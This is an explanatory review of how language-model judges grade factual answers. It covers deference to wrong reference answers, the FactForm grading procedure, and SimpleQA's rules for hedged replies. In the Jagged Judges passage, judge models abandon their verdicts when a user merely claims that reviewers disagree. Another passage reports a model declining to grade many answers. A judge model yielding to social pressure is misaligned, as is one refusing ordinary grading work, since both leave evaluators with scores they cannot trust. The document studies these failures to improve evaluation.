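### Whether a judge should overrule a bad reference

Someone could object that these judges were behaving sensibly, since a teacher whose answer sheet listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy would assume a misprint and mark "Shere Khan" correct.

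Judges that follow the reference can do harm when the reference is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-checking system in which a software bug had reversed some labels. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, but its label marked it as compliant. The system under test correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and scored the report as a false alarm.

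*Judging Against the Reference* argues that a judge in this kind of test should compare the answer with the reference, even if the judge would have answered differently. The paper accepts that many of its swaps look implausible, but says they were needed to create a controlled conflict. It adds that a reference can legitimately differ from what a judge learned in training, since the fact may have changed or the test may store false answers on purpose, as in experiments that train a model on false facts.

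The argument for following the reference is convincing when the test's references have been carefully checked. If a country has elected a new president since the judge's training ended, a judge that relies on its training data will reject the right answer and accept the outdated one. The test designer can't tell from the final score how often this happened.

The objection is stronger when the references haven't been checked. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's references are wrong, and a model answers every question correctly. A judge that always follows the reference would give the model 95%, while one that recognized every wrong reference and accepted the correct answers would give it 100%.

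But the objection does not explain GPT-4o's results. The sensible teacher would correct the answer sheet and accept "Shere Khan". GPT-4o was not doing this, because with random swaps on SciQ it rejected 85.5% of the true answers, as well as most of the answers that matched the reference.

Conflicts also occur with unaltered references. For *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the researchers checked 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades by hand and found one error, in which the judge had ignored the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was written as if it asked about the cast of a film. The reply was that the children in the story have no names, which answers a more obvious reading of the question. The judge's grade was arguably fairer than one based on the reference would have been, but 30 grades are too few to estimate how often this happens.

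### Tests of newer judges

Later studies suggest that newer judges often follow a wrong reference, although none of them repeats the random swaps on short factual questions.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The judges saw no solution, the correct one or a false one, for example with the sign flipped or the main number doubled. The researchers compared the marks with those of human markers who had the correct solution. A judge that follows a false solution therefore makes an error in this study, whereas it would be grading correctly in the swapped-reference experiment.

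The average error, as a share of the available marks, was 0.07–0.11 with the correct solution and 0.22–0.38 with the false one. Every judge did worse with a false solution than with none. GPT-5.2's error, for instance, was 0.13 without a solution and 0.38 with a false one.

The judges did not rely entirely on the false solution. On the 652 answers that the human markers had given full marks, the judges' average error with a false solution was 0.29–0.60. Complete reliance on it would have left most of these answers with little or no credit, for an average error close to 1. The prompt may explain part of this, because it told judges to be strict but also to give credit for a clearly correct alternative method. The experiment therefore did not test whether judges would follow an instruction to use only the reference.

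Stronger evidence of deference comes from tasks where the judge has little knowledge of its own. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses software, such as the ID of a rental car. The reference was a short text that gave the expected value and its source. The researchers changed only the value, replacing the right one with a wrong one.

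On two benchmarks, all four judges followed the changed references. Their acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. The judges included Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, but no leading commercial model. These results are compatible with the swapped-reference experiment, because a judge has no knowledge from training about a rental car's ID that could conflict with the reference. The explanation of where the value came from may also have made the false references more credible.

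The result was different on a third benchmark, where the wrong values came from simple rules instead of real models' mistakes. The judges rarely accepted these values even without a reference. When the reference contained one of them, three of the four judges accepted far fewer right values, but none accepted many more wrong ones. GPT-4o had similarly rejected both right and wrong answers on SciQ.

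*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges would trust an official-looking record over documents in the same prompt. The judges had to notice when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw summaries of both standards, which usually made the replacement clear. In 24 cases, the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations without the record and 1 with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9.

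Warning these three models that the record was incomplete restored most of their lost catches, but also brought back some false alarms. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, recovered at most 5 of the 13 catches it had lost. A judge's deference therefore depends partly on how the prompt describes the material, and judges may defer more to a reference presented as authoritative than to one described as possibly wrong.

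Shah and colleagues also gave judges a way to report that the record conflicted with the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 14 of the 24 cases, and the other judges rarely or never did. A similar option in a grading prompt would let a judge follow the reference and still report that it looks wrong, so that a person could check it. But with most of these judges, a designer could not assume that a reference was correct just because the judge hadn't reported a problem.

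## Correct answers that the reference omits: the FactForm study

A judge that follows the reference will reject a correct answer if the reference leaves it out. For example, one trivia dataset gives only Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, although Columbus is now larger. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) measured how often reference-only judges make such errors. They then built FactForm, a grading procedure that uses outside evidence when an answer doesn't match the reference.

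### How often references miss correct answers

During development, a judge that was given only the references graded 624 short answers as correct or incorrect. It rejected 66 answers that human labelers had marked correct and accepted 5 that they had marked incorrect. Most of the wrong rejections came from incomplete references. So while an answer that matched the reference was very likely to be correct, one that didn't match could still be correct.

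The researchers looked more closely at 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that human annotators found correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339. Judges given retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780, still well short of full credit.

Those 26 answers come from the dataset behind *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, in which people labelled the answers of five question-answering systems from 2023. The labels follow the stored references even when these contain factual errors, so "incorrect" means only that an answer disagrees with the reference. For the question of whether Star Wars was a book or a movie first, the reference is "film", although the novelization came out in 1976, the year before the film.

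In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues checked the references for 52 questions and found 11 partly wrong. Others were too narrow, such as one that gave only where a river ends when the question asked where it starts and ends.

### A side effect on measured confidence

Strict errors can also distort research on how confident models should be. Many models can state a probability that their answer is correct, and developers often adjust these probabilities with a rule fitted to graded answers. They choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the grade (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

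Suppose a model gives a correct answer with a confidence of 1.00, and a rule lowers that confidence to 0.72. If the judge correctly grades the answer 1, the squared difference between confidence and grade rises from 0 to 0.08, so the adjustment does harm. If the judge wrongly grades the answer 0, the squared difference falls from 1 to 0.52, and the adjustment seems to help. Strict errors therefore favour rules that lower a model's confidence in its correct answers.

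In the pilot, the rules that Feng and colleagues chose using exact-match grades seemed to improve the Brier score by 0.239. Against human grades for the same 141 answers, the rules worsened the score by 0.103. If a system had given only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the rules would have held back 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than the original confidence scores, and only 7.8 more wrong ones. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 255 new questions, the score worsened by only 0.017, which could be due to chance.

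### How FactForm grades an answer

FactForm collects its evidence using only the question. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia search queries, and a program keeps about 4,000 characters of relevant passages. A second call to the model condenses these into a note of at most six sentences, or reports that the passages don't settle the question. Neither call includes the candidate answer, which might otherwise bias the search towards pages that mention it, whether or not it is right.

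The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form:

1. It decides whether the reply commits to one answer, lists several without choosing, or gives none. A reply that expresses doubt and then gives an answer counts as one answer.
2. It compares the answer with the references alone. An answer that means the same as any reference, or is more specific and consistent with it, is a match, and the judge doesn't consult the note.
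3. If there is no match, it checks whether the note supports or contradicts the answer.
4. If the answer differs from every reference and the note doesn't settle the matter, it uses its own knowledge.
5. It checks whether the reply states anything false about the very thing the question asks, even if the answer matched a reference.

A program turns these choices into a score. In the table, the last two columns come from the confirmation test described below.

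| Outcome | Score | Share of answers | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
| No match, note supports | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
| No match, note contradicts | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
| Less precise than the references, note unhelpful | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
| Only some of the requested items, note unhelpful | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Different, judge believes it correct | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
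| Different, judge unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, judge believes it incorrect | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |
| Several answers, none chosen | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
| No answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |

If the judge finds a false statement in step 5, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability *h* that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. If *B* is the score from the form, the final score *s* is:

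*s* = 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*

The researchers chose the values in the table by hand. They later recalculated the results with 729 other sets of values, and the size of the errors barely changed.

The Ohio question shows how the steps work. The candidate answer, "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus," commits to one city, so the judge compares it with the references, which list Cleveland and several variants, including the misspelling "Clevelnad". Columbus doesn't match them, so the judge checks the note, which supports Columbus. *B* is therefore 1, and the judge never reaches the step that uses its own knowledge. Because *h* is close to 1, the final score is too, and it averaged 1.00 over two runs. A judge that saw only the references gave the same answer 0.

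Two other answers show how the procedure can fail. One question asked which number on the Beaufort scale, a measure of wind strength, corresponds to a gale. The reference was 8 and the candidate answer was 9. The retrieved note loosely described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9, so FactForm gave the wrong answer a score of 0.98. Another question asked which team has the nickname "Black Caps". The answer "New Zealand Cricket" scored 0.02 because the judge treated it as different from the national cricket team, although the human annotators accepted it.

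### The confirmation test

The researchers then drew 998 new answers, one per question, from the 2023 dataset. They fixed the procedure and the criteria for success in advance, and scored all the answers before anyone labelled them. Two annotators labelled 400 of them, looking up the facts without seeing the references or the scores. These were all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three reference-only judges, and 233 chosen at random from the rest. The researchers weighted the results to represent the whole sample. After they set aside 16 replies that gave no answer or whose correctness nobody could settle, 272 correct and 112 incorrect answers remained.

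Because scores can fall between 0 and 1, strict error here is the average credit that correct answers lose, and lenient error is the average credit that wrong answers receive. Balanced error is the mean of the two. Every judge in the table uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Method | Strict error | Lenient error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Reply contains a reference | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
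| Judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| Judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

FactForm had the lowest balanced error, at 0.077. The next best was the binary judge, which grades answers only as correct or incorrect, at 0.112. FactForm also had a lower strict error than the binary judge, at 0.082 against 0.198. But it gave wrong answers almost three times as much credit, with a lenient error of 0.073 against 0.027.

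Whether this is a good trade depends on the model being tested. At these error rates, a model that is right 70% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 57% with the binary judge and 66% with FactForm. A model that is right 20% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 18% with the binary judge and 24% with FactForm. Below a true accuracy of about 26%, the binary judge would give the closer estimate, because lenient errors matter more when most of the answers are wrong.

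The sample also favours FactForm. About half of the sampled answers failed when graded against the references, whereas the original dataset's human graders rejected only 10% to 35% of each system's answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the failed answers in their sample were correct and about 4% of the passing ones were wrong. Correct answers that failed therefore made up about 22% of all correct answers in the sample. If only a fifth of the answers had failed, that share would be about 7%, and a reference-only judge would make far fewer strict errors.

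The binary judge was more accurate than FactForm on the answers that the references accept, with a balanced error of 0.192 against 0.244. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that their judge did slightly worse on questions with one correct answer when it had both the reference and background knowledge than when it had the reference alone. If the references are complete and up to date, extra evidence may add more errors than it removes.

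With a different judge model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had a higher balanced error than the three reference-only judges (0.071 versus 0.050 to 0.051) on the 285 labelled answers that every method graded. The differences could be due to chance, and these answers were easier than the rest, because Terra had declined to grade many of the others without FactForm's form. The study therefore gives good evidence for FactForm with one inexpensive judge, but not for judges in general. FactForm costs about four times as much as a reference-only judge, although that is only about $3.40 per thousand answers.

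### Letting the judge overrule the reference

An easier remedy is to let the judge use its own knowledge to accept correct answers that the reference omits. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) did this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, which compares models' answers to the same questions asked singly and in groups of five. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reference for each question, but its prompt included a clause called "World Knowledge Override".

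The clause lets the judge accept an answer that is wrong or too vague when compared with the reference, if the answer is a "demonstrably true, widely accepted, and commonly known fact" that answers the question directly and specifically enough. Niche, controversial and obscure facts don't qualify. The judge's checklist also includes whether the answer is at least as good as the reference and keeps any of its important details. Under the prompt, the judge should use the clause sparingly.

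The prompt's own example shows how hard this clause is to apply. The question asks who is considered the primary inventor of the telephone, and the reference answer is Alexander Graham Bell. The answer "Antonio Meucci conceived the telephone first" counts as correct if the judge's knowledge strongly supports Meucci. But people still dispute who invented the telephone, so the rule against controversial facts seems to exclude this answer. Two judges could reasonably grade it differently.

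Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that their judge agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of the facts in long ones. These figures are for the whole prompt, so they don't show whether the clause helped.

A version of FactForm without the note better shows what a judge's own knowledge can add, because the judge turned directly to that knowledge when an answer differed from the references. This version had a balanced error of 0.087, compared with 0.077 for the full FactForm and 0.112 for the binary judge. Part of the improvement over the binary judge probably came from the form itself, which gives partial credit to less precise answers. But the judge's knowledge was also reliable. In the full procedure, 95% of the different answers that the judge believed correct were correct, compared with 81% of the unmatched answers that the note supported.

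That result may not carry over to harder tests, because the questions came from search queries and trivia, which a recent model is likely to answer well. Without a reference, Krumdick and colleagues' judges graded little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves. FactForm reduces this risk by using the judge's own knowledge last and giving an answer that rests on it at most 0.75 on the form, whereas the override clause gives such an answer full credit.

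Neither remedy suits a test with deliberately false references, because either may lead the judge to accept the true answer as well as the false one.

### Repairing the references

Test designers can also correct the references before anyone uses them. Haas and colleagues did this when they turned the 4,326-question SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified. After removing similar questions and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 left. They checked the references against the original sources and the output of models with web search. They corrected some answers, and dropped questions that were ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers.

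The table shows how each step changed the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on those the model attempted. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F-score is close to its accuracy on all questions.

| Stage | Questions | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking the sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
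| After resolving conflicts, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After removing conflicts, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding acceptable numeric ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 |

The last step gives the clearest evidence because the questions stayed the same. Adding ranges alone raised the F-score from 56.5 to 58.4, or about 20 more answers graded as correct. In the earlier steps, the score could have risen partly because the removed questions were hard.

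SimpleQA's original prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference was 8,282, so the judge rejected the answer 8,333. The revised reference is a range from 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 now passes. Haas and colleagues, who set the ranges, require an exact match for counts up to 50 and for fixed values, and generally allow about 1% for numbers up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones.

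These ranges can be too generous. Another question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, but the judge is told to accept anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model that guessed 2.1 million would get full credit without knowing the number. As in FactForm, the change that prevents strict errors also allows some lenient ones.

The small difference between Gemini's F-scores on SimpleQA (55.1) and the new version (55.6) does not show the full effect of these repairs. After adding the ranges, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly, to keep the test difficult.

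A few grading errors can change the measured accuracy on a small test. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a reference answer that listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who had won eight. Correcting it and accepting several answers that exact match had wrongly rejected raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Anthropic's Sonnet.

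On difficult science questions, the effect can be much larger. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six benchmarks. After their corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, and the physicists checked only questions that the model had missed on every attempt. They would not have found a wrong reference answer that the model matched, so their corrections could hardly lower its score.

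Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are more convincing. The physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% before the repairs to 87.2% after, with the same judge both times. Some repairs added missing assumptions to the question instead of changing the reference, so the gain doesn't come only from corrected references.

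A reference can also include more than the question asks for. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, which draws on their work at UK AISI, gives the example of a question that asks only for the name of the current UK prime minister. If the reference also says when that person was elected, the judge may mark a correct name as wrong or only partly right. The paper recommends leaving out such context. SimpleQA Verified's prompt addresses the same problem by telling the judge to require only what the question asks for. For example, if the reference gives both the number and the title of a television episode, either one is enough.

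Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen usually revise the question and the reference together, over two or three rounds of trial answers. If an answer is hard to grade, they take that as a sign that the reference needs work. In their sample prompt, they tell the judge that the marking guidance is exhaustive and forbid it to use outside information when marking an answer correct. The trial answers therefore need to be varied enough to reveal any correct answers that the guidance omits.

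## When a hedged answer counts as no answer: SimpleQA and its 2025 revision

Even with a complete and correct reference, a judge needs a rule for grading replies that express doubt. Several current tests take theirs from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that Haas and colleagues at Google later revised as SimpleQA Verified. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA with a grading prompt that has the judge mark each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.

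OpenAI included a "not attempted" grade in SimpleQA to measure whether models can distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while giving as few wrong answers as possible.

### How the three grades work

The judge marks a reply "incorrect" if anything in it contradicts the reference answer. A reply with no contradiction counts as "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it doesn't.

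Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Reply | Contains the reference | Contradicts the reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Yes | No | Correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | No | Yes | Incorrect |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Yes | Yes | Incorrect |
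| "I don't know the answer to that question" | No | No | Not attempted |
| Advice to look it up online | No | No | Not attempted |

Expressing doubt does not affect either check, so a hedged answer gets the same grade as it would without the hedge. A reply that correctly names Weghorst but adds "I think van Dijk scored" is therefore graded incorrect, because van Dijk is a wrong answer even when hedged.

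The prompt's examples concern the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The reply "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded correct. A reply that one child may be called James, with advice to check, is graded incorrect. If the model says that it can't answer without searching the web but that Obama has two children, the reply is graded "not attempted" because the statement about two children is true but doesn't give their names.

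Expressing doubt can still change the grade of an incomplete answer. When the reference has two names, the reply "Malia" is graded incorrect, but a reply that gives Malia and expresses doubt about the other child's name is graded not attempted. Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference. Presumably the bare name implies that it is the whole answer, which contradicts the reference.

Grading that ignores hedges measures a model's knowledge separately from its confidence, which researchers can measure in other ways. Wei and colleagues, for example, asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. But a model gets no credit for warning readers about a wrong answer, while TruthfulQA's human graders did give some credit for this.

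How much a hedge should count depends partly on how well it predicts errors. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* by asking five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that left out essential information. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A judge that treated every hedged answer as not attempted would therefore have discarded the 36% that were right. Hedges were also a poor warning of errors, because about three quarters of the wrong answers had none.

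### Early checks and an unclear case

Wei and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy only informally. They read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades.

The researchers also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions to check the references. The judge rejected 56 of these answers, and the researchers found that 15 of the rejections were wrong. If all the accepted answers were right, the judge wrongly rejected about 1.6% of right answers.

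Both checks suggest that the judge handled ordinary replies well. They are weaker evidence about borderline replies, which were probably rare in these samples. Models have also changed since then. Haas and colleagues note that newer models often give longer replies with more information than the question requires, which leaves more for the judge to interpret.

The 2024 prompt is least clear about lists of guesses. It allows "hedging and guessing" in a correct reply, as long as the reply includes the full reference and nothing incorrect. But one of its examples of an incorrect reply offers three possible pairs of names, including the right one, without choosing between them. The example fits the rule if every wrong guess counts as incorrect information. But a judge could also reason that "it could be Malia and Jackie" only mentions a possibility, and accept the reply.

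### Ten grades for each reply

To find replies that were hard for the judge to grade, Haas and colleagues collected answers to SimpleQA Verified from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times with the original prompt. They then read the replies whose grades varied most.

They ran the judge at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next piece of text. If a model would choose an option with probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability of choosing that option is proportional to:

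*p*^(1/*T*)

A higher temperature makes close decisions easier to detect. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge would grade a reply correct 90% of the time and not attempted 10% of the time. At temperature 2, the probabilities become 75% and 25%. The chance that ten grades include at least one of each rises from 65% to 94%.

This method finds replies that the judge grades inconsistently. It can't find replies that get the same wrong grade all ten times. Haas and colleagues also don't report how common the confusing replies were, so their test identifies the kinds of problem but not their effect on scores.

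They found four recurring patterns. Two led the judge to disagree with itself about whether an answer was correct:

- **Extra information or a correction.** Asked who governed Assam between two dates in 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa, then added that he had stayed in office until 1950.
- **An approximate number.** Asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour, a model said three per minute, or 180 per hour. The reference was 200.

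The others led it to disagree about whether the model had attempted an answer:

- **A claim that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find.** Asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, a model said it could not find such a player. It suggested that his name might be slightly different or that he might have played at a lower level. The reference was Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo.
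- **A soft refusal, a hedge or an objection to the question.** Asked how many years Burt had worked in the Optics and Design department in the television series *Severance*, a model said that the show gives no exact number but makes clear that he had been there a very long time. The reference was 7.

The *Severance* reply shows why the original definitions were hard to apply. It doesn't give a different number, which suggests "not attempted". But it claims that the show never gives the number, which is false if the reference is right. Any contradiction of the reference makes a reply incorrect, so a judge could defend either grade.

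The Guzmán reply is closer to an admission of ignorance. The model reported that its search had failed, but the player could still exist. A judge could also read the reply as doubting that such a professional player exists, which would challenge the question.

### The revised rule

Haas and colleagues changed the prompt in response, lengthening it from 963 words to 1,124. Under the new version, the judge considers only the part of the reply that directly answers the question. It ignores extra information and corrections to the question unless they contradict the reference, so the answer about Assam now counts as correct. For numbers, the judge uses the ranges the researchers had added to the references.

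A reply may hedge and mention several candidate answers, but it must eventually commit to one, which the judge then grades. If the reply never commits, the judge marks it as "not attempted".

| Kind of reply | 2024 prompt | 2025 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, with doubt | Correct | Correct |
| Wrong answer, with doubt | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Several candidates, then a commitment to the right one | Unclear | Correct |
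| Several candidates including the right one, with no commitment | Incorrect, according to an example | Not attempted |
| Statement that the model can't find the information | No matching example | Not attempted |

The new "not attempted" examples include a reply that the model "cannot find any information" and another that the text it was given doesn't contain the answer. These resemble the Guzmán and *Severance* replies. By contrast, *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test based on SimpleQA, counts false refusals as incorrect.

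Haas and colleagues introduced the commitment rule so that a model could not benefit from listing guesses. Suppose a model's best guess has probability *b* of being right, and a list of its guesses has probability *c* of including the right answer. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the lists that include the right answer, listing produces more correct grades than committing whenever:

*qc* > *b*

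For example, if *b* is 40% and *c* is 90%, listing is the better strategy once the judge accepts more than about 44% of such lists. A judge that followed the 2024 example strictly would accept none, so listing helped only if the judge was inconsistent. The revision states the rule directly, which should keep *q* close to zero. A model can still mention several candidates before choosing one, but this doesn't improve its grade, because the judge grades only the final choice.

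The revision is also more lenient toward replies that list possible answers without choosing one. These used to count as wrong and now count as no answer, so they no longer lower attempted accuracy, the share of correct replies among those graded correct or incorrect. This seems reasonable when a model really can't choose, since a list of possibilities is at least as informative as "I don't know".

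The new prompt is still unclear about lists that leave out the right answer. Suppose a model answers the Hibbett question with "Either Boston University or Harvard". The reply doesn't commit to one university, which suggests "not attempted". But it rules out the right one, and under the prompt's explanation, a "not attempted" reply contains nothing that contradicts the reference. The prompt's only example of an undecided list includes the right names, so it doesn't settle this case.

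Haas and colleagues don't report repeating the ten-grade test with the new prompt. Their changes address the problems they found, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Other versions in use

Researchers have continued to use different rules since the revision. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the original wording on hedges and still lists an undecided reply among its incorrect examples. Its default judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini, matched human judgments 84% of the time overall.

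The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even a random guess as an attempt. The judge must ignore explanations and expressions of doubt, and mark a reply correct if it "matches, implies or covers the correct answer". A judge that followed this wording literally could give full credit to a list of guesses that includes the right one.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the SimpleQA scheme but adds a grade of "unknown" for when the judge can't tell whether a reply agrees with the reference. The researchers found that this made the grading more accurate. They also average three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each reply. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in the grades, but it can't correct a judge that misreads the same kind of reply every time.

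These differences make it hard to compare results across tests that all describe their grades as correct, incorrect and not attempted.

### How judges grade hedged answers

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether hedges affect the grades given by judges that have a reference answer. They took 2,000 human-graded answers from the 2023 dataset that Feng and colleagues later used to test FactForm. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add an expression of certainty or doubt, and people checked and edited the results. The factual content stayed the same, so the grade should have too.

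The table shows the results for the answers that came from GPT-4, of which people had marked 844 right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Right answers accepted: hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Wrong answers rejected: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
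| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers expressed doubt. They also rejected more wrong ones, so the hedges made them stricter in general. The fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, became slightly more lenient.

With GPT-4o as the judge, these 1,000 answers would score about 81% when stated plainly and 64% with hedges, although their true accuracy is 84.4% in both cases. A developer who trained a model to express doubt more often might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had become less accurate.

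Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are less sensitive to these expressions. That holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on GPT-4's correct answers, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only 5.2. The effect also depended on which system wrote the answers, as GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on correct answers from Microsoft's New Bing.

The judges in this experiment could grade a reply only as correct or incorrect. Some of the added hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a separate grade for uncertain replies might have been reasonable. SimpleQA's judge has such a grade, along with an example of a hedged answer that counts as correct. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when judges have no clear rule for hedged answers. Some of the other prompts Lee and colleagues tried reduced the effect but did not remove it.

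Newer judges that use a version of the SimpleQA prompt seem much more consistent. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) studied whether models decline to answer when their instructions reward it. Two judges, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, graded about 3,300 of the replies. They agreed 97.5% of the time on whether the model had attempted an answer. Among the replies both graded as attempts, they agreed on correctness 98.2% of the time.

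Moon also labelled 300 replies without knowing the judges' grades, had a Claude model label them separately, and then resolved the disagreements. The Qwen judge matched the final labels on 97.1% of the 240 replies chosen at random, with a κ of 0.95. The other 60 were harder cases, chosen because the Qwen judge disagreed with a simple program. On those, the judge matched 86.7% of the final labels and the program matched 10.0%.

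The program counted a reply as declining to answer if its first sentence contained a phrase that signaled this. But a reply can begin with such a phrase and then give an answer, or decline without using one. On 1,000 replies from OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, the program and the Qwen judge disagreed 207 times about whether the model had answered. Moon gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. Replacing the judge's decisions with the program's lowered the average score from −0.27 to −0.54. The definition of a non-answer can therefore change scores substantially when a test penalizes wrong answers.

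### Whether judges keep to their verdict

A judge may also have to decide whether a reply is hedged at all. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how stable this judgment is with nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The replies answered prompts about political opinions. The study counted caveats and opposing arguments as hedging, as well as statements of uncertainty, so its results may not apply directly to short factual answers.

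When the researchers repeated the same request ten times, the hedged-or-not label changed in only 0.1% of cases, and adding a random string to the prompt didn't change that figure. Labels for whether a reply refused the request changed more often, 8.0% of the time with repetition alone. Some of the stability comes from the researchers setting the temperature to 0 where they could, which removed most of the randomness that Haas and colleagues deliberately increased.

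The labels were far less stable when someone challenged them. In conversations of up to ten turns, mild doubt changed 11.9% of the hedging labels. A claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed changed 54.0%, and about 90% of those changes were from "not hedged" to "hedged". On a five-point scale, the same claim substantially changed 31.6% of the ratings.

Benchmark judges normally grade each reply once and never face such a challenge, so the 0.1% is the more relevant figure for them. But it measures only repeatability. The dataset has no agreed labels for hedging, so the study can't show whether the original verdicts were right. The high rate of change when judges were challenged suggests that many verdicts rested on a distinction they could easily argue either way.

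### Whether people agree about hedges

Hedging affects human graders less than it affects judge models. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of their answers to nine people, with three people grading each version. Average accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The graders agreed with each other somewhat less about the hedged answers, with an average κ of 0.676, compared with 0.786 for the plain ones.

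People find it harder to agree on whether a reply expresses doubt than on whether it is correct. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters graded some of the same replies. Their agreement (κ) was 0.853 for correctness but only 0.498 for verbal uncertainty, which they coded as hedged, qualified or assertive. Replies with words such as "I think" and "might" counted as hedged, while plain statements and replies with words such as "likely" and "generally" counted as qualified. The boundary between these two categories is subtle, since "likely" and "might" both express doubt.

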